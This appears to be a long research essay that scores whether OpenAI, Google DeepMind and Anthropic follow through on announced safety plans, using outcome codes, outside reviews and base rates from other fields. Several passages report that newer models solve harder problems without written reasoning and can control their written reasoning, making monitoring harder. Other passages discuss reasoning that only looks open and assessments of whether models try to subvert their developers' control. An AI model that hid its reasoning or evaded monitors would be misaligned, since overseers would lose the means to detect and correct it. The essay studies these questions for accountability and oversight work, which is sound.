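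The clearest example comes from mathematics. Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models in the same test had solved nothing harder than a six-minute problem. These times are estimates, but modest errors in them would not change the conclusion because the increase is nearly sevenfold.

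AISI also found that recent models could control their written reasoning better than older ones, though they struggled to do so over very long texts. Researchers had instructed the models to do this, so the test doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Mills (2026) raises the possibility in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may even be getting safer as they get harder to monitor. It is difficult to be confident about that, because reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out whether it is safe.

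### How the companies plan to respond

Google DeepMind, which expanded its work on monitoring models' reasoning, has the most explicit fallback if it can no longer do that monitoring. Shah and Farquhar expect the company to rely next on AI control, the approach behind its roadmap for containing misaligned agents. They also consider preparing for models without readable reasoning a key goal of the company's interpretability research, a field in which it has scaled back its ambitions.

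OpenAI says it is investing more in a combination of other methods. *Astra is hard to monitor* is sceptical, arguing that there is currently no promising backup plan. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI's August monitoring system already inspects models' internal activity, but the company has not yet shown how much this inspection can catch without the written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Coordination could help if companies would otherwise feel forced to follow competitors in adopting less readable designs.

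Anthropic has said less about its plans. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish, as OpenAI already has, how its models' skill at predicting text relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

Developers might also be able to slow the decline through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a method that would improve even a model's least readable reasoning without damaging its abilities. However, the model could learn to write reasoning that only looks open. The researchers reduce this risk by never training the model against a particular monitor, but concede that no training objective can rule it out. Korbak and colleagues warned about the same risk in 2025 and advised caution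 about training a model's reasoning directly.

### What makes a change of plan justified

A developer that abandons a plan for good reasons should be able to show other researchers the evidence against that plan and name the work that will replace it, since "other priorities" could mean anything. The evidence should come no later than the decision, because a company can nearly always find a reason afterwards.

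Google DeepMind's decision on autoencoders does well on all three. The team published its experiment, including dataset sizes and scores, and outside research largely supported its findings. It named the work that would replace autoencoders in the same post. By July 2026 it had model-diffing tools and was using probes in production, although it had said less about its planned work on deceptive models. The team had the evidence before it made the decision, and has since admitted that it should have looked for it sooner.

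This also makes the decision easier to trust than a change that happens to save money or suit a product. Probes are useful in a product, but Google DeepMind had compared simple probes with autoencoders before it put more advanced probes into Gemini.

Chain-of-thought monitoring also became a priority for good reasons. The theoretical argument for it was public, early tests supported it, and researchers warned from the start that it might not last. OpenAI and AISI have already published strong evidence for moving away from it. But before a company relies less on written reasoning, it should test its new methods on the same misbehaviour and report how much they catch, because monitoring, though weakening, may still work better than they do.

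| Announced item | Code | Beside the code |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: scale sparse autoencoders and study their basic science | Replaced | Some tools still released, including Gemma Scope 2 |
| Anthropic: interpretability reliably detects most model problems by 2027 | Not yet due | No public measure of progress |
| Google DeepMind: research on monitoring | Expanded | Now includes readability tests and monitors on internal agents |
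| OpenAI: tests of chain-of-thought monitorability | Expanded | Datasets released, and a decline reported for Astra |

The recommendations in the 2025 position paper get no code because its authors did not speak for their companies.

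## What outside checks and other fields show about kept plans

Outsiders regularly grade AI companies on safety, but the main scorecards and reviews measure what the companies disclose or how dangerous their current models are. None compares a research plan with the research that followed. Researchers in other fields have made similar comparisons. Of about a thousand companies with emissions targets due in 2020, 9% missed them and another 31% stopped reporting on them. In medicine, researchers stop 25% to 30% of randomised trials early.

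### OpenAI's high score on the White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, the same month OpenAI announced Superalignment. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges.

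For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. They searched what the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

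The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI led Anthropic by a single indicator, and the scorers often disagreed at first, so the top two could easily have been reversed.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, but its detailed results give 22.9%. The difference comes from the software company Palantir, which the researchers list among the companies that scored zero but give full marks in their table.

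OpenAI could lead the table despite the dispute over its promised compute because only one of the 30 indicators covers whether a company advances AI safety research. A company gets the same point whether it devotes a fifth of its compute to that research or a hundredth. Twelve of the 16 companies got the point, including Apple. A company could earn it partly by announcing a plan. Anthropic got it for describing its research directions, including process-oriented learning, and it is still unclear what work on process-oriented learning followed.

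The researchers also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, which ruled out nearly everything the public knows about the Superalignment team's compute. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

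Another indicator, whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, is more relevant to the compute dispute. To pass, a company needs documents showing that such a team exists and has adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Counting the press reports would probably not have changed OpenAI's score much, because OpenAI had already failed this indicator, the most relevant one, and it was worth only 3.3 percentage points.

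The score measures how many of the promised activities a company has publicly documented to at least a minimum standard. It helps identify companies that signed the commitments and then published almost nothing about them, but it doesn't measure how much work a company did or how good that work was. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments.

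A good reason to exclude leaks is that reporters follow OpenAI more closely than most of the other 15 companies, so a score that included press reports would partly measure press attention. But excluding them leaves each company in control of all the evidence against it. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did and whether they did anything differently because of it. Knowing whether the commitment changed anything would be particularly useful for research plans, since developers often announce work they have already begun.

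### The AI Safety Index

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. For the July edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material, including news reports, and a voluntary survey of the companies.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
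| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |

OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition. The index uses the American scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed that by 0.02. Its lower grade therefore does not necessarily mean that its conduct got much worse. Anthropic was similarly close to a B-.

The grade for existential safety is the most relevant to the companies' research plans, and it is the lowest grade for all three. It is based on only four indicators, compared with ten for information sharing. The reviewers judged the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate" and questioned the reliance on interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

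This is a judgement about whether the companies chose good plans and got good enough results. A developer could do all the interpretability research it announced and still get a D because the reviewers doubt that interpretability can keep people safe. The index comes closer to measuring follow-through when reviewers criticise companies for weakening their pledges to pause, but those pledges are promises about conduct, and most research plans contain nothing similar.

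Expert reviewers can consider how serious an effort is, which a yes-or-no indicator can't, but their grades are harder to reproduce. The panel consists mostly of academics but includes the founders of two campaigning organisations, Encode and Evitable. A different panel might have graded existential safety more generously, but seems less likely to have reversed the large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three, all of which failed.

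### Counts of safety papers

Neither scorecard shows what share of a company's research concerns safety. Researchers have tried to estimate it from published papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. Their count is a good guide to which subjects the companies were publishing on, but it can't show safety's share of research because it doesn't include a total for all research.

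For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them, or 12.5%, as safety or reliability research. This figure combines companies and universities, and reliability includes work that a company would do anyway to improve its products. They also found that the companies were concentrating increasingly on alignment and testing before release, and paying less attention to problems that arise once people use the models.

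The share of a company's published papers that are about safety can be a poor measure of how much of its research effort goes to safety. Suppose a company writes 100 papers a year, 10 of them about safety. If it starts keeping 50 of the others secret for commercial reasons, the safety share of its published papers rises from 10% to 20%, even though it does no more safety work. Papers also vary widely in the labor and computing they require. One may need a single researcher and a small model, while another may need weeks on thousands of chips.

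A count of staff or chip-hours would avoid these problems, but no frontier developer publishes one that separates safety from other research. Outsiders therefore can't use paper counts to check a commitment like OpenAI's 20% pledge.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, has had much better access at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR could talk to Anthropic's researchers and see the company's internal training metrics, as well as the benchmark scores of models it had not released. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

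In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Anthropic's July policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated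 a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

METR and Anthropic were therefore close on the number but differed on how to describe it to the public. METR had the better case, because a reader who saw only "not yet" would have thought Anthropic was more confident than it was.

METR's second document covers October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded in her own opinion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

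Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where the missing evidence mattered, so readers can see that it disagreed even though the redactions hid its reasons.

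METR's earlier reviews had different terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the company's reliance on a survey of 16 employees, in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

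*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review in October, based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let them publish it without redactions.

All these reviews are about present risk. METR asked whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe and how much they were speeding up research. It did not check whether Anthropic had done the safety research it announced. One finding still matters for the company's plans, because Anthropic expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by the time it crosses this threshold. If Cotra is right that Anthropic has already crossed it, the company had fully carried out five of its twelve self-graded goals at that point.

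### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic had promised outside evaluators permanent access, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. In November, OpenAI named the four organisations in the first phase of assessments.

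| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
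| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He is particularly doubtful about Goodfire, whose role seems to him a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that the organization's access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. In return, Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the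 unredacted findings.

Contact with staff is also limited. If an employee approaches Apollo's team and OpenAI has not approved that person in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing".

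OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Altman's promise counts as "partly carried out" because outsiders are getting access to unreleased models, training records and raw reasoning, a substantial part of what an employee might see. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, which could change this rating.

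Like METR's reviews of Anthropic, the programme covers current models and safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them. Nobody is assessing whether OpenAI gave alignment research the promised compute or is still working on each part of its 2023 agenda.

The assessors may still provide independent information about results, which most of the evidence about research plans lacks. OpenAI has built the automated searches for misbehaviour that it announced in 2023. If Apollo finds that those searches would miss a model working against its developers, OpenAI will have carried out that part of its plan without getting the safety it wanted.

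The rules on assessors' conversations matter more for checking plans than for checking present risk. An assessor can test a model without talking to anyone, but usually learns that a project has stalled from the people who used to work on it.

### Emissions targets

Nobody has followed up a large group of AI safety plans, so the closest substitute for a success rate comes from other fields. Corporate emissions targets closely resemble these plans in form because companies choose them voluntarily, announce them with a date, and mostly report on their own progress.

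*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 stopped reporting on their targets without stating an outcome.

The success rate depends almost entirely on how one counts the companies that did not report an outcome. Among companies with a known outcome, 88% succeeded. The rate falls to 61% if all the others failed and rises to 92% if they all succeeded. Companies have an obvious reason to report success, so the true rate is probably closer to 61%. A record of AI safety plans that left out every item coded "cannot be checked" would probably overstate how many plans were kept for the same reason.

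Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets. They also found no significant effects on share prices, the tone of press coverage or the companies' environmental ratings. Yet when companies first announced the targets, press coverage became more favourable and their ratings improved. If announcements of safety research work the same way, companies gain from making them and lose little by not following through. OpenAI's pledge is a partial exception, since it drew far more scrutiny than a typical emissions target.

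The comparison has limits. Accounting standards exist for calculating emissions, but there is no agreed measure of progress on alignment. Companies also know many ways to reduce emissions, while a safety researcher may be looking for a method that doesn't exist. Both differences suggest ambitious safety goals would have a lower success rate. The pandemic may also have lowered some companies' emissions in 2020 by reducing their activity.

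### Randomised trials

Medical trials are more like safety research because their results are uncertain and stopping can be the right decision. They also leave an unusually complete record. Researchers need an ethics committee's approval before they begin, so the committee's files include trials that nobody later mentions.

In *Prevalence, characteristics, and publication of discontinued randomized trials* (2014), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues used such files to follow 1,017 trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. After a median of almost 12 years, researchers had discontinued 253 of them, or 25%. The most common reason was difficulty recruiting patients, which ended 101 trials. Researchers had reported only 38% of the discontinuations to the ethics committee.

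The share of trials that stop early has not fallen since. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) found that 30% of 326 trials approved in 2012 had stopped early, again most often because of poor recruitment.

A trial that can't find patients ends because it lacks something it needs, not because its idea was wrong, and an AI safety project that can't get compute or staff may end the same way. Recruitment problems caused fewer than half of the discontinuations in the 2014 study, however, and some trials stop because the treatment is clearly harmful, useless or effective. A discontinuation rate therefore doesn't measure how often promises are broken.

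The 2014 study also suggests that a lack of publication is only weak evidence that work stopped. Researchers never published 55% of the discontinued trials, but they also never published 34% of the completed ones. If a quarter of all trials are discontinued and the rest are completed, the chance that an unpublished trial was discontinued is about 35%, up from 25% for trials in general. Companies' unpublished safety research presents a similar problem, although nobody knows the corresponding percentages.

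A clinical trial is narrower than most items in a safety overview. Its protocol specifies the treatment, the number of patients and the outcome to measure, and the researchers usually have funding before they start. A trial is therefore more like Google DeepMind's planned debate experiments than a company's general intention to work on interpretability. A broad intention is easier to fulfil, as Anthropic's 2023 portfolio was, but also easier to abandon, because no committee keeps a record of it.

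### Software projects

Software projects are the closest comparison for tools that a developer promises to build, such as a monitoring system or a prototype. El Emam and Koru surveyed IT managers in 2005 and 2007 for *A Replicated Survey of IT Software Project Failures* (2008). Organisations had cancelled 15.5% of the projects in the first survey and 11.5% in the second before delivering anything. The managers were describing their own organisations' projects, so the true rates could be higher.

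Delays and overspending can be severe even when a project survives. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the plans for 1,471 IT projects with what happened. The average project cost 27% more than planned. But one in six projects went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%, a delay that would turn a four-year plan into nearly seven years of work.

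Most of these projects were for an organisation's own use, so it had no need to advertise them. Products announced publicly can differ, because the announcement itself may be useful to the company. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, studied "vaporware", software that reached the market long after its promised date. They found signs that some firms had deliberately announced products too early in order to discourage competitors from entering the market. A safety plan can also serve a purpose before anyone carries it out, such as attracting researchers or reassuring regulators.

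Customers eventually notice when software does not arrive, and they can test it when it does. Most tools in a safety plan are for the developer's own use, so outsiders may not notice that one is late or missing until an accident shows that it was needed.

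## How far to discount a newly announced plan

Based on the record so far, a reader can start by assuming a roughly 55% to 70% chance that a frontier developer will do research it has announced, and about a 65% chance that it will meet a dated goal. The record gives almost no basis for estimating whether it will keep a promise of compute or money. These estimates are rough, but a reader can improve them by looking at how the company worded the statement and who would notice if it did nothing.

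### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of a firm that wants to hire Sally but doesn't know her ability, which she does. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

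An AI company that announces a safety plan has some reason to be honest with the researchers it hopes to recruit, because people who join and find that the promised work doesn't exist may leave and talk to reporters. But it also gains from seeming careful to regulators and customers, whether or not it is.

Most announcements fall somewhere between Sally's two cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in such cases the better-informed side will reveal only a broad range in which the truth lies. Suppose a company's real effort on a plan is a number between 0 and 1, readers consider every value equally likely, and the company wants them to believe the number is 0.1 higher than it is. If readers believed exact figures, every company would add 0.1. If readers subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, companies would add 0.2, and so on until readers could learn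 nothing from exact figures.

Two vague messages can still be informative. If companies below 0.3 call their effort "modest" and companies above 0.3 call it "serious", readers guess the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company at 0.3 wants readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it gains nothing by switching. Companies below 0.3 do better with "modest" and companies above it with "serious". The boundary is 0.5 minus twice the amount by which companies want to exaggerate. If that amount is 0.25 or more, the boundary falls to zero or below, and even vague messages become uninformative.

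Vague wording may therefore be the most that a company can say and still be believed, so it isn't proof of bad faith, although it doesn't tell readers much. Farrell and Rabin note that ignoring cheap talk altogether is always consistent with rationality, but that people sensibly start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

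### What makes an announcement credible

A promise is more believable if it would be costly for a company that didn't intend to keep it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes two well-known ways to do this. The speaker can incur a cost it will never recover (sunk costs), or arrange to incur one only if it breaks its word (tying hands). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies both to AI, along with two others. Instalment costs are spread over time, such as the cost of continuing to account for how data centres use their AI chips. Reducible costs are incurred at the start but can shrink later, such as the cost of investing in more interpretable models.

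Instalment costs are probably the most useful signal for a research plan that lasts years, because the company has to keep bearing them as the work goes on. A sunk cost shows that a company was serious when it spent the money, but it can still lose interest afterwards. Tying its hands with a public promise works only if someone can detect a breach and penalise the company for it. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute but published no accounts, so it faced no consequences until insiders talked to reporters.

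Readers can also be fairly confident that a company will keep a promise to do safety work that it needs in order to release models, such as monitoring and risk assessments. But because the company needs this work anyway, the promise is little evidence of how much it cares about safety.

### The planning fallacy

People often miss targets they sincerely meant to meet. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, gave the name "planning fallacy" to the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, and observed that it often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating. Their explanation was that people think through the steps of the project in front of them and ignore how similar projects turned out. A building, for example, is finished on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or unusual weather. If a project faces ten independent hazards like these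 and has a 95% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all ten is about 60%.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses to predict when they would submit them. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The 56-day average excludes four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

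The students' predictions were still informative, since those who predicted a later date tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). A reader should therefore correct a company's timetable rather than ignore it. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the optimistic bias by telling people to connect their forecast to their own past experience. When people predicted somebody else's finishing time, they expected the work to take longer than it did. Outsiders who read a company's plan are also predicting somebody else's work, so they can easily discount the plan too much.

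Safety research is less predictable than finishing a nearly complete thesis, which suggests larger errors in estimating how long it will take. The penalties that make a promise credible deter companies from promising work they don't intend to do, but they will not fix the planning fallacy, which affects sincere companies too.

### The procedure

A reader can first split the announcement into single statements and classify each as a resource pledge, a research bet, a dated goal, a new team or a promise about conduct. The success rate for that kind of statement is then a first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky recommend the same first steps and discuss the trade-off in choosing how broad a class to use. A broad class has more cases, but they may be poor matches, while a narrow one, such as a single company's compute pledges, may contain only one case.

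Next, adjust the rate for what this particular statement contains.

| Feature | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| A stated unit, so that readers know what to count | Add 5 if present, subtract 5 if absent |
| A date | The same, except for dated goals, whose rate already reflects it |
| A named person responsible | Add 5 if present, subtract 5 if absent |
| An outside judge who can publish a disagreement | Add 10 if present |
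| Dependence on one executive's support | Subtract 10 |

The sizes of the adjustments are judgements. A unit and a date add points because they suggest that someone at the company has worked out what the goal involves, and because they make it harder to neglect the work quietly, although they also make the goal easier to miss. The last row is based mainly on the Superalignment team, whose trouble getting compute reportedly worsened after it lost Sutskever.

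The adjustments are small on purpose. Kahneman and Tversky argue that a forecast should move away from the average for its class only as far as such impressions have proved reliable, or

estimate = class rate + reliability × (impression − class rate).

Suppose a well-written plan leaves a reader 95% sure that the company will carry it out, but companies carry out only 60% of comparable plans. If the reader's impressions have a reliability of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is 60 + 0.3 × (95 − 60), or about 70%. This method was originally offered as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically, and the same caution applies here.

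Readers can separately estimate the chances that the planned work will happen, that the company will publish it if it happens, and that it will succeed if it happens. If those chances are 70%, 60% and 30%, outsiders have a 42% chance of seeing the work, and the plan has a 21% chance of achieving its purpose. Multiplying all three numbers would understate the chance of success, because the work can succeed without being published.

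The discount is the difference between the confidence a company expressed in its plan and the reader's estimate of the chance that the company will carry it out. A flat promise implies confidence close to 100%. The goals in which Anthropic expressed "moderate" confidence imply much less, so a reader who gives them a 60% chance is hardly discounting them.

### Starting rates from the outcome codes

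The outcome codes cover 47 statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Seven are "not yet due" and eight "cannot be checked", which leaves 32 with a known outcome. Counting "carried out" and "expanded" as successes, the rate for each kind of statement is

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count for each kind, so a handful of cases cannot produce a rate of 0% or 100%.

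| Kind of statement | Successes | Rate | 90% range | Rate if "cannot be checked" counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research bet | 12 of 17 | 68% | 50% to 84% | 54% |
| Dated goal | 6 of 9 | 64% | 39% to 85% | 64% |
| Promise about conduct | 2 of 4 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 50% |
| New team | 0 of 2 | 25% | 2% to 63% | 20% |
| Resource pledge | 0 of 0 | 50% | 5% to 95% | 25% |

The promises about conduct are Google DeepMind's safety framework, OpenAI's risk assessments, Anthropic's commitment to pause and Altman's offer of access for evaluators. The two resource pledges are OpenAI's compute and its grants. Neither has a known outcome, so the 50% in the last row comes entirely from the formula.

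The ranges show where the true rate probably lies if every rate was equally plausible at the start and the cases are independent. The real uncertainty is wider because the cases are not independent: ten of the research bets come from one Google DeepMind plan, and seven of the dated goals come from one Anthropic roadmap. The rates also depend heavily on what is counted. If "partly carried out" counted as success, the rate for research bets would rise from 68% to 89%. If Anthropic's two easiest goals were left out, the rate for dated goals would fall to 56%.

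The choice of cases also distorts the rates. OpenAI's teams are in the tally largely because their troubles made the news. Suppose companies announce 100 safety teams, of which 80 last and 20 close. If reporters write about half of the closures but only one in twenty of the survivors, someone who relied on the press would find ten closures and four survivors. The formula would then give a success rate of 31%, when the true rate is 80%.

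Companies' own documents distort the rates in the opposite direction, because the companies choose what to include. So the rate for new teams is probably too low, and the rate for dated goals is probably too high to apply to goals an outsider might set.

### Updating on silence

Suppose a company announced a line of research two years ago and has published nothing about it since. A reader thought there was a 0.6 chance that the work would still be going on. The reader also thinks there is a 0.3 chance of seeing no publication if the work continues, and a 0.9 chance if it has stopped. (The second figure is below 1 because a team can publish finished work after a project ends.)

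| | Chance before | Chance of silence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work continues | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Work has stopped | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.54 |

The chance that the work continues is now 0.18/0.54, or one third.

How much a company's silence about a plan should lower the reader's estimate that it was carried out depends heavily on how often the company publishes work that is going well. In the 2014 study of medical trials, 34% of completed trials and 55% of discontinued ones went unpublished. At those rates, silence would lower the estimate only from 60% to 48%. If a company keeps most of its safety research secret, its silence is even weaker evidence that it dropped the plan.

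*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Published experiments are closer to disclosure, since other researchers can examine them. A company with good results and no need for secrecy would normally want to show them, so silence counts against it. Silence is weaker evidence when the research could help attackers or competitors. Statements from named insiders also deserve weight. Two Google DeepMind researchers say the company's debate experiments continue, which is better evidence than the absence of a paper.

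### Two live statements

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "working to scale alignment and safety measures alongside capabilities". On a modest reading, this means that OpenAI will do more safety work next year than this year. That is perhaps 90% likely, but largely because OpenAI is growing fast and will probably do more of almost everything.

On a more demanding reading, the staff and compute that OpenAI gives to safety will grow at least as fast as what it gives to making models more capable. This is a resource pledge, so the starting rate is 50%. The statement has no unit, date or named person responsible, so the estimate falls to 35%. OpenAI has never published how it divides its compute between the two, so the chance that it would publish the evidence is perhaps 10%. Outsiders would then have less than a 4% chance of seeing the demanding version confirmed. If alignment has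 a 30% chance of keeping pace with capabilities when its resources do, the chance of success by this route is about 10%.

A discount of 65 points would still be unfair to OpenAI, which warned in the same passage that alignment might not keep up and did not make an unconditional promise. Readers lose little by treating the sentence as a description of OpenAI's intentions.

The second statement has a deadline of December 31, 2026. In September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord on AI safety that had no dates. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model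 safety and announce "a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls" by the end of the year.

The estimate for the roadmap starts at 64%, the completion rate for dated goals. It gains 5 points because anyone can tell whether a roadmap has been published, and loses 5 because the list of deadlines names no one responsible. It gains another 10 because the White House task force that agreed the dates can publicly object if a company misses one, which brings the estimate to 74%.

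That estimate is probably still too low, because a company can meet the deadline by writing a document, and Anthropic already publishes a roadmap. An 85% chance seems reasonable for any one company. If the six companies decided independently, the chance that all of them would publish on time would be 38%, but they face the same political pressure, so the true figure is higher. A 50% chance per company would be generous for a roadmap that names particular controls and gives each a date. Publication needs no separate estimate, because the goal is itself an announcement. Nobody can estimate the chance of success until the companies name the controls.

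By January 31, 2027, the companies are supposed to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, which takes more than producing a document but is harder for outsiders to see. They only "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by then, so they could miss that date without breaking the pledge. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

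Readers can soon test estimates like these. Anthropic has a proposal due on December 15 about how governments can support outside evaluators, including who pays them and what protects their independence. Three more of its goals are due by mid-January. Readers who write down now how likely Anthropic is to meet each deadline can check by February whether the adjustments made their estimates more accurate than the plain rates, and revise the adjustments if they didn't.

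### Objections to discounting

Discounting a company's announced plans need not penalize it for publishing them. Suppose a reader gives a silent company a 30% chance of doing some piece of research and, after discounting, gives a company that has announced it a 60% chance. The announcement still counts in the second company's favor. Counting only failures would be unfair, because a company that finishes seven of ten announced projects has three visible failures, while a company that announces nothing has none. A poor record should lower a reader's confidence in a company's next promise, but it is not evidence that the company does less safety work than its rivals.

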